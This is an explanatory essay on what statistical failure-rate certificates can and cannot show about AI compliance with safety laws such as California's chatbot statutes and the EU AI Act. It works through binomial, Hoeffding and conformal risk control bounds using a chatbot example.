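# Certifying that AI systems comply with safety regulations: what statistical certification can and cannot establish

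## What a statistical certificate says and what compliance means

To certify an AI system statistically, testers draw cases at random, count the failures, and calculate a rate that the system's true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to treat AI systems in a similar way to aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. They object that the main AI laws and frameworks call for safe systems without giving a number for acceptable risk or a technical method of checking it. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) calculate a limit of this kind for text that large language models generate, and they call such guarantees crucial for "certifiable compliance with regulatory standards".

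Getting from a limit on a failure rate to a finding that a company has obeyed the law takes several steps, most of which are not statistical.

### A chatbot under California law

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), for example, regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Operators may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent "the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". At a minimum, the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, and operators must publish details of the protocol online. In September 2026 the governor approved a second law, which rewrote the rules for children but left the wording of the protocol requirement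 unchanged, as the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) page confirms.

The duty in the enacted text is chiefly about what the chatbot produces, but some official summaries focus on what users express. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysis describes protocols to detect, remove and respond to suicidal ideation that users express, which resembles the wording of SB 243's reporting section. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill likewise describes a protocol for addressing what a user expresses to the chatbot. A tester who counted missed hotline referrals and one who counted harmful replies would be measuring different things, yet each could cite an official description in support.

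SB 243 does not specify a failure rate. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but neither requirement produces a count of harmful replies.

Suppose an operator wants evidence that its protocol works. It draws 3,000 conversations at random, and reviewers check each one for suicide or self-harm content produced by the chatbot. They find none. This supports an upper bound of about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, on the share of conversations in which the chatbot produces such content. If the true share were 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain no such content only about 5% of the time.

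If the chatbot holds a million conversations a day, a violation rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 violations a day, or 365,000 a year. The real number may be much lower, or even zero. But 3,000 conversations are 0.3% of a day's traffic, and finding no violations in them cannot rule out any rate below 0.1%.

The reviewers use "violation" to mean a conversation that contains forbidden content. In SB 243, which lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, the word means a breach of the statute. A chatbot can produce a harmful reply without its operator necessarily having breached a duty to maintain a protocol. From here on, "violation" always refers to an output or a conversation, and "breach" means breaking the law.

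### What the certificate contains

A statistical certificate is a statement that a system's failure rate under defined test conditions is at most a given number, with a stated confidence. Four quantities are enough to describe a certificate.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| p | True failure rate: the unknown share of cases in which the system fails | Unknown |
| u | Certified bound: the upper limit on p that the test supports | About 0.1% |
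| e | Error probability: the chance that the procedure yields a bound below the true rate | 5%, so confidence (1 − e) is 95% |
| t | Tolerated rate: the highest failure rate that a rule or authority accepts | None in the statute |

The true failure rate, p, is defined only for a system and a particular input distribution, meaning the population of prompts or situations from which testers draw their cases. The same chatbot will probably have a higher p for conversations with people in crisis than for a random day's conversations.

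The 95% describes the testing procedure. If many operators tested their chatbots this way, at most about one in twenty would get a bound that was too low. The 95% does not mean that 95% of conversations are safe or, strictly speaking, that there is a 95% probability that this particular chatbot fails less than once in a thousand conversations.

Testers compute u from data, while t is a decision about how much harm to tolerate. A certificate passes if u is at most t, so it can't pass until someone sets t. Levy and Perl's proposal separates these two tasks. First, a competent authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies, which they describe as a normative act with consequences for civil liability. Engineers then compute an upper bound on the failure rate, which they can do without access to the model's internals. Because the limit is public,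 anyone can repeat the test against it to confirm or refute the certificate. The chatbot operator has computed an upper bound, but no authority has set the acceptable failure probability or the range of inputs.

Kang and colleagues take the target level of risk as given and do not discuss who should choose it. Their method finds settings for the language model that keep the risk of its output below that level. They measure risk with a guardrail model, a classifier that scores inputs or outputs for safety, rather than as a share of bad conversations. The risk of each generated text is one minus the score that the guardrail model assigns to the label "safe". The guardrail model is thus the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output is a violation. In the chatbot example, the judges are human reviewers.

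Levy and Perl write δ for the tolerated rate, while Kang and colleagues write δ for the error probability. A reader who assumes δ means the same thing in both papers will confuse a policy choice with a statistical one. The table uses a separate letter for each quantity.

### Compliance and the ways of showing it

Compliance means meeting the duties that a law, standard or binding policy imposes. Under SB 243, it depends first on what the operator does. An operator that has not published details of its protocol is in breach even if its chatbot has never produced self-harm content, and a certificate with a bound of 0.1%, or even 0.0001%, would not change this. It is harder to judge an operator that maintains and publishes a serious protocol but whose chatbot occasionally produces such content, because the statute sets no threshold that separates tolerable failures from a protocol that is published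 but not followed.

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires one before a high-risk system goes on the market. The assessment can wrongly find that a system complies. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that providers were to certify their systems against harmonized technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards missed their August 2025 deadline, and providers then worked out their own definitions of what the law required. The article imagines an agency that screens for fraud with no standard for an acceptable false-positive rate. The agency or its vendor documents how the system performs, and when people are harmed, courts and regulators use that document to decide whether anyone complied. They may also reject it, so a provider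 that passes its own assessment has not necessarily complied.

An audit examines an organization's practices and records against set criteria. Audits under recent California law mostly assess the organization rather than the AI system. The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have created standards for judging whether an AI system or model itself meets California's legal requirements. Under the law on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, only auditors on a state registry may offer or conduct covered AI audits from 2029.

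A statistical certificate might fit into the child safety audits that SB 1119 introduces. An independent auditor must report whether the operator has established policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. The report must also document the testing of the operator's safeguards, which could include the 3,000 conversations. Those conversations would give the auditor little information for the rest of the report, such as which senior staff are responsible for the controls.

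A company's own report is not an audit, even when a statute requires the report. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 243 once included third-party audits, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters over the changes.

A benchmark score, which is a system's result on a fixed set of test items, is the term most easily confused with a certificate. If the 3,000 conversations had been 3,000 prompts from a published test set, and the chatbot had answered every one safely, its score would be perfect. But we couldn't use that score to calculate a limit on failures in use, because nobody drew the prompts at random from what users type. A certificate's calculation is valid only if the cases are a random sample from the population that the certificate covers. A benchmark score also has no built-in pass mark, whereas a certificate passes or fails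 once t is known.

Levy and Perl give an empirical reason for distrusting benchmarks as grounds for approval. They cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's syntax switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed wording of each question, but it also applies to certificates if the sample leaves out the wordings that users choose. California's legislature seems to share some of the distrust. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator who evaluated a chatbot solely on public benchmarks to justify not evaluating it in any other way.

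### From certificate to compliance in seven premises

An operator who offers the clean sample of 3,000 as proof of compliance with SB 243 is making an argument, usually without stating it. The full argument follows, with an example from the chatbot case of how each premise could be false.

1. The testers computed the bound validly, so that the chance of u falling below p is no more than e. This is false if they kept drawing new samples until one came up clean and reported only that one.
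2. The bound limits the right quantity. This is false if u caps the average score of a guardrail model when the legal question is how many conversations contain harmful content.
3. The judge labels outputs correctly. This is false if reviewers miss encouragement to self-harm because it comes in slang or inside a role-play.
4. The label matches the legal category. This is false if the reviewers' instructions cover only methods of suicide, while "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" in the statute takes in more.
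5. The test conditions match the conditions of use. This is false if the operator has replaced the underlying model since the reviewers did their reading.
6. The bound is no higher than a rate that the law accepts, so that u is at most t. This is false if the law accepts only a lower rate, or has no accepted rate at all.
7. The law gives that result legal effect. This is false if the duty turns on something else, such as the quality of the protocol, and a passing test does not settle it.

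Together, these seven premises imply that the operator has met the duty. If any of them is false, the operator may still be complying with SB 243, but the certificate does not show it.

A strong premise also cannot make up for a weak one. Suppose the operator pays reviewers to read ten times as many conversations, and they find no violations in 30,000. The bound drops to about 0.01%, and the violations it allows fall from 1,000 a day to 100. That would help with the sixth premise if an accepted rate existed. But if the reviewers' instructions left out half of what the statute covers, the reviewers still haven't checked any of the 30,000 conversations for violations of that half.

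## What AI safety laws ask developers to show

Whether the chatbot operator's clean sample of 3,000 conversations helps show compliance depends on what the law requires. Some laws require a developer to follow a procedure, and some require it to achieve or avoid a particular result. Others set an open-ended standard, such as reasonable care or acceptable risk, and someone has to judge whether the developer has met it. AI laws often combine these duties in a single article.

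### Three kinds of duty

A process duty requires a developer to do something, such as write a risk plan, test the system or report incidents. SB 243's requirement to maintain a protocol is one example. A bound on output failures can prove that the developer did the required testing, but a low bound can't make up for a skipped step, as with the operator that never published its protocol. A high failure rate doesn't prove a breach either. If a law requires a company to test its model, publish a safety plan and review the plan every year, a company that does all three and finds a failure rate of 2% has obeyed the law, unless its plan promised a lower rate.

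A result duty requires a particular outcome, however careful the developer was. Suppose a law said that an image generator must never produce sexual images of children. Testers could prove a breach by finding one such image, but they could never prove compliance by sampling, because any upper bound on the failure rate calculated from a sample is above zero. Even showing that a breach is very unlikely can take an enormous sample. If failures are independent, a generator that makes a million images has at least a 95% chance of producing no forbidden ones only if its true failure rate is below about 1 in 20 million. To certify that rate at 95% confidence, testers would need nearly 60 million images without a single failure, which is almost 60 times as many as the generator will make.

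A law could instead set a maximum rate, for example one forbidden image in 100,000. A valid bound at or below that rate would then directly prove compliance. None of the laws discussed below sets such a maximum.

An open-ended standard uses a word like "reasonable", "appropriate" or "acceptable". A statistical bound is useful evidence that a system meets such a standard, but it can't prove this on its own. Suppose a company shows that its hiring software wrongly rejects at most 3% of qualified applicants. A regulator must still decide whether 3% is acceptable in hiring. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, the company could fall short at 3% if it had ignored a cheap fix that would have lowered the rate to 1%.

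### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement or border control. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that the EU product laws listed in Annex I already cover.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to Annex I systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must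 comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the requirements.

Article 9 mostly requires providers to follow a process. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists. It must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revisit the analysis using data collected after the sale. The process must leave only risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both from each hazard and overall, which is an open-ended standard. The article does not specify who judges this. In practice the provider usually does, and according to VDE, a German electrical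 engineering association, a provider who finds the remaining risk unacceptable may not put the system on the market.

Article 9 also contains the passage that comes closest to describing a statistical certificate. It requires providers to test their systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider that set its tolerated rate at 1% in advance, drew a random sample and obtained a bound of 0.6% would fit this wording very well. But the article sets no number, so a provider that chose 20% and obtained a bound of 15% could make the same argument. An authority would have to reply that 20% was not an appropriate threshold, using reasons from outside the article.

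Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", again without a minimum. It also requires providers to declare their accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. I think this matters more than the word "appropriate", because others can test a declared level.

A customer or an authority could check a reported accuracy figure against its own sample. But a single figure can average harmless mistakes together with errors that make someone lose a job.

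Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets these requirements. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. So the maker of a hiring tool first assesses its own compliance, and keeps documents that an authority can later use to assess it.

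Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonized standards (European technical standards written at the European Commission's request) or common specifications that the Commission provides instead. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has approved to assess products. According to the Commission's *Annex VII* page, this body reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It may demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model only if it needs it and has exhausted all other reasonable means. If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". This is not a statistical certificate, and the annex doesn't require it to include a failure rate.

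For Annex I products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that product law already prescribes. The Digital Omnibus lets manufacturers keep any existing option to assess themselves only if they have applied harmonized standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

A lot therefore depends on standards that are late. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still under development. That guideline predates the Omnibus. According to VDE, the risk management standard, EN 18228, ranks safe design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by protective measures and then information and training for users. Providers can use this ranking to choose measures, but it doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough.

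Assessors also lack accepted methods. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) found no concrete, systematic way to assess AI safety components in industrial machinery that notified bodies accept, although one exists for traditional software. They recommend an assurance argument, which breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A certified bound could be part of that evidence, but they describe turning a safety requirement into a measurable property of a model as a great challenge. The Omnibus has since moved machinery to a separate track, where the Commission must write matching AI requirements that apply by August 2, 2028.

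### A ban on results that depends on safeguards

The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, and these bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system's ability to produce such material does not by itself make it illegal, so the bans are not pure result duties. A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to produce the material. For other systems, the ban applies only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

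The preamble says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider could use a statistical certificate as evidence of a reduced likelihood. For example, if testers sent an image generator 30,000 prompts drawn at random from realistic attempts at misuse, and none produced a forbidden image, the provider could say that at most about 0.01% of such attempts succeed. This would not show that the safeguards were state of the art, or that they reduced the likelihood "sufficiently", which the law does not define with a figure. Testing for this material can itself raise legal problems, so the preamble says that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate evaluation of a system's compliance where national law provides a defense.

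### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models whose harms could spread widely across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art protocols, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

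These are mainly process duties. The article requires providers to mitigate risks but does not specify by how much or set a failure rate. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. This is a good way to find failures, but the attempts are usually not a random sample, so counting the successful ones does not produce a bound on the failure rate.

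Until a harmonized standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply. Those who don't follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The preamble to the Omnibus says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonized standards, do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still disagree that a provider following the code complies. The Commission must also assess whether the codes cover the duties in Article 55 and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

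### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

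Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and adds a yearly independent audit. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber passed before the governor signed the final Act, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone create a biological weapon. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including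 the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer defines these thresholds itself, and they concern what a model can do rather than its failure rate, which is how often it does something wrong.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the new audits compliance audits, which is closer to the bill than "safety audits of frontier AI models", the term used in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report need not include any measurement of how a model behaves. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the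 state's emergency management agency. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones.

### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is not a law. The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

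All five commitments are about process. None includes a failure rate or a date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had tested a model.

The table compares the instruments. Its last column gives the nearest thing to a tolerated failure rate, since none of them names one.

| Instrument | Main kind of duty | Who shows what to whom | Applies from | Nearest thing to a tolerated rate |
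|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Process, ending in an open-ended standard | Provider documents its risk management for itself, a notified body or authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | Thresholds that the provider sets before testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Open-ended standard | Provider declares accuracy to users | December 2027 or August 2028 | The declared accuracy level |
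| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Result, qualified by an open-ended standard | Provider must be able to show authorities adequate safeguards | December 2026 | "Reliably prevent" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Process | Provider shows the Commission how it evaluates and mitigates risk | August 2025 | None |
| California SB 53 | Process | Developer publishes a framework and reports incidents to the state | January 2026 | Whatever the developer's framework contains |
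| New York RAISE Act | Process | Developer publishes a framework and reports incidents to the state | January 2027 | Whatever the developer's framework contains |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process | Developer opens its records to an auditor, whose redacted report goes to the state and the public | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Capability thresholds that the developer defines |
| White House accord | Process, voluntary | Company reports to its own board committee and hires an auditor | December 2026 and January 2027 | Internal standards that the company sets |

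### Why legislators choose process duties

The best argument for process duties is that some outcomes, such as catastrophes, can't be measured in advance. If a model has a small chance of helping someone kill 50 people, testers would learn almost nothing about that chance from 3,000 conversations without a failure, and waiting for a failure to happen would defeat the purpose of the law. A regulator can still check whether the developer looked for dangerous capabilities, restricted access to the model and planned for an emergency.

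Measurement is hard even for less extreme harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and to predict how people will use or misuse a system. If a legislature wrote a failure rate into law today, it might choose a test that measures the wrong thing, and developers would then have to work toward passing that test.

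Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 on related grounds. They argue that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. To address this, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. If this works, process duties will give legislators some of the knowledge they need to write better rules later.

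### The objection that documents claim nothing testable

A company can satisfy a process duty with documents that make no testable claim about what its system does. For example, if a framework says that the company "applies safeguards in proportion to the level of risk", no output from the model could contradict it. Levy and Perl's proposed certificate does make a testable claim, because anyone could rerun the test and find that the failure rate was too high.

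The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that verify companies' financial records. Accountants can recalculate the figures in those records, but a safety framework may not contain any figures. If the framework is vague, an auditor can confirm that the company followed it without learning whether it made anyone safer.

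Just Security proposes testing an AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. Article 9 seems to fail this test for now, because the provider picks the thresholds and usually judges the remaining risk too. Just Security illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm had grown.

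A process law can still make a numerical safety claim enforceable if the developer chooses to make one. Under the Illinois bill, a developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If a framework says that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can check that number and the attorney general can act on it. A statistical certificate would then be directly relevant. But the bill does not require any such number, and a developer that volunteers one takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Article 15 of the EU AI Act handles this better because it requires every provider of a high-risk system to declare an accuracy level, though it doesn't say what the level should be.

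The case for relying on process alone is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for common failures. Wrongful fraud accusations, unfair rejections by hiring software and chatbot replies that encourage self-harm happen often enough for testers to sample and count. With 26,000 families wrongly accused, even a small random check of flagged cases would probably have exposed the problem.

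## How a bound on a failure rate is computed

When failures are frequent enough to sample, testers can compute a bound on the failure rate in a few lines of arithmetic. They need the number of cases they drew, the number that failed, and the error probability they accept.

### A sample with no failures

Suppose a fraction p of a chatbot's conversations contain a violation. A randomly chosen conversation then has probability 1 − p of containing no violation. If testers draw n conversations independently, the probability that none contains a violation is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises.

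To get the bound, the testers find the failure rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly e, the error probability:

(1 − p)^n = e

The solution is the certified bound, u = 1 − e^(1/n), where e is the error probability, not the constant 2.718. With n = 3,000 and e = 0.05, u is 0.0998%, which is the "about 0.1%" in the chatbot operator's certificate.

At 95% confidence the formula simplifies to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use it when a side effect of interest never appeared in trials. If 1,500 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the company can claim only that the risk is at most about 1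 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a drug never causes the effect.

The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* counts as an advantage over the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the bound from the operator's 3,000 clean conversations would rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

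### A sample with some failures

If the reviewers find one violation, the testers need the probability of getting one failure or none. They look for the failure rate at which this probability equals e:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = e

The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. For k observed failures, the left side becomes the probability of k or fewer failures. The solution is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

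One violation in 3,000 conversations raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. To certify 0.1%, the operator would need about 4,740 conversations with one violation, or about 6,300 with two.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The interval splits the error probability equally between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after n samples with no failures is about 3.7/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires 3,688 samples without a failure. A certificate requires only the upper limit, so testers can assign the whole 5% error probability to it and use 2,995 samples instead, provided they decide to do so before seeing the data.

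Many evaluators instead report an average plus or minus about two standard errors, a method that relies on the central limit theorem. If the sample contains no failures, the average and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the testers drew three conversations or 3,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method because language-model tests rarely have the large number of independent samples it requires.

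The exact formulas work with small samples, but they still require independent cases. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from 300 users, ten from each, and each user's conversations were either all clean or all bad. The operator would in effect have tested 300 cases, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

Testers can create a similar problem by reusing prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A certificate is about the wider population, so 30 replies to each of 100 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent cases.

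### When the loss is a score

The binomial formulas work only when each case either passes or fails. Some tests use a graded loss instead, such as the share of a tumor that a scan-reading system misses, or a guardrail model's score between 0 and 1. For these, testers often use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent losses between 0 and 1:

u = average loss + √(ln(1/e) / 2n)

An operator could also use this formula for pass-or-fail results, but the bound would be much looser. With 3,000 clean conversations the average loss is zero, so the bound equals the second term, 2.2%, which is more than 20 times the exact bound. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean conversations.

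Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because it covers the worst case, in which half the losses are 0 and half are 1, and sample averages vary a lot by chance. Averages vary much less when failures are rare, but the formula doesn't account for this. Its margin also shrinks only with the square root of n, so a bound ten times lower takes 100 times as many samples, compared with ten times as many under the exact formula.

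| Certified bound (u), at 95% confidence | Samples needed with no failures | Samples needed with one failure | Samples needed with no failures, using Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | About 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 150 million |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 1.5 trillion |

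Better bounds exist for graded losses. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample's variance, and one common version needs about 8,600 clean samples to certify a 0.1% bound. Betting bounds adapt to the data as they arrive. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and risk target, in tasks such as extracting names from text. At strict targets, Hoeffding certified 51 of them, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes beat Bernstein, so testers can't pick one bound for every job.

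No bound can certify a system whose true error rate is above the tolerated rate, unless the system sometimes declines to answer. Kotte calculates how often it must decline. A system that is wrong 24% of the time must decline at least 15.6% of cases to reach a 10% error rate on the cases it answers, even if it would have gotten every declined case wrong.

### Choosing a setting and certifying it

So far we have assumed that the system is fixed before the test. But operators often want to use test data to choose a setting, such as how strict a safety filter should be, and then certify the result. This is risky because the setting that looks best may have scored well partly by luck.

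*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating each possible setting as a separate hypothesis. For example, if the chatbot operator adds a guardrail model that scores every draft reply for self-harm content and blocks those that score above a cutoff, each possible cutoff is a separate hypothesis.

1. The operator collects a calibration set, which is a random sample of conversations that played no part in training. Reviewers label the draft replies.
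2. It defines a loss. Here the loss is 1 if a harmful reply would get past the filter and 0 otherwise.
3. It lists the candidate settings, say 20 cutoffs from strictest to loosest.
4. It tests each cutoff. The starting assumption is that the failure rate at this cutoff is above the tolerated rate, t. The operator calculates a p-value, which limits how likely such a good result would be if the assumption were true. With no failures in n conversations, the p-value is (1 − t)^n.
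5. It keeps the cutoffs whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of tests, and chooses one of them. If none passes, there is no certificate.

The simplest way to account for multiple tests in the last step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability by the number of tests. With 20 cutoffs, each p-value must be at most 0.25% instead of 5%, and a cutoff needs 5,989 conversations without a failure to pass at a failure-rate limit of 0.1%.

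Fixed-sequence testing often needs fewer conversations. The operator orders the cutoffs before looking at the data, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The operator can't approve any cutoff whose true failure rate is too high without approving the first such cutoff in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So 2,995 clean conversations are enough, as long as the operator starts with cutoffs that are likely to pass.

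After either correction, the operator may choose any cutoff that passed, even using the same data to decide. It would probably choose the loosest, which blocks the fewest harmless replies.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes an earlier method, which calculates an upper bound on the risk at every setting and picks the loosest setting whose bound is below the target, provided the bounds at all stricter settings are too. It works only if the risk never rises as the setting gets stricter. The share of all conversations in which a harmful reply gets through meets this condition, but the share of harmful replies among those the chatbot sends may not, because a stricter cutoff might mostly block good replies. Learn then Test works for both measures.

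Conformal risk control replaces the separate tests with one calculation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the loosest setting that satisfies

(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ t

where B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 in the chatbot example. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary conversation that goes as badly as possible. The proof relies on symmetry. If the next conversation comes from the same population as the calibration set, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 conversations. Its expected loss, at a setting chosen using all of them, is therefore their average loss, which that setting keeps at or below t. The formula's extra B ensures that the operator's actual setting is at least as strict.

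With no failures, this method needs only 999 conversations for a target of 0.1%, a third of what the exact bound needs, because its guarantee is weaker. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expected loss is an average over both the next case and the calibration data. Some calibration sets lead to a setting with a true failure rate above the target, and others offset them with rates below it. If the cutoff can take any value on a continuous scale and the operator picks the loosest one with no failures in 999 conversations, the true failure rate at that cutoff will be above 0.1% about 37% of the time.

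An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues has the same pattern. They used 1,000 images to calibrate a system that outlines gut polyps, so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The mean stayed under 10%, as the method guarantees, but it was so close to the target and the spread was so wide that many individual splits must have gone over. Part of the spread came from measuring the miss rate on only 781 images.

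Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter. Without this property, the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to other losses by measuring the procedure's stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. The guarantee is looser when the procedure is less stable.

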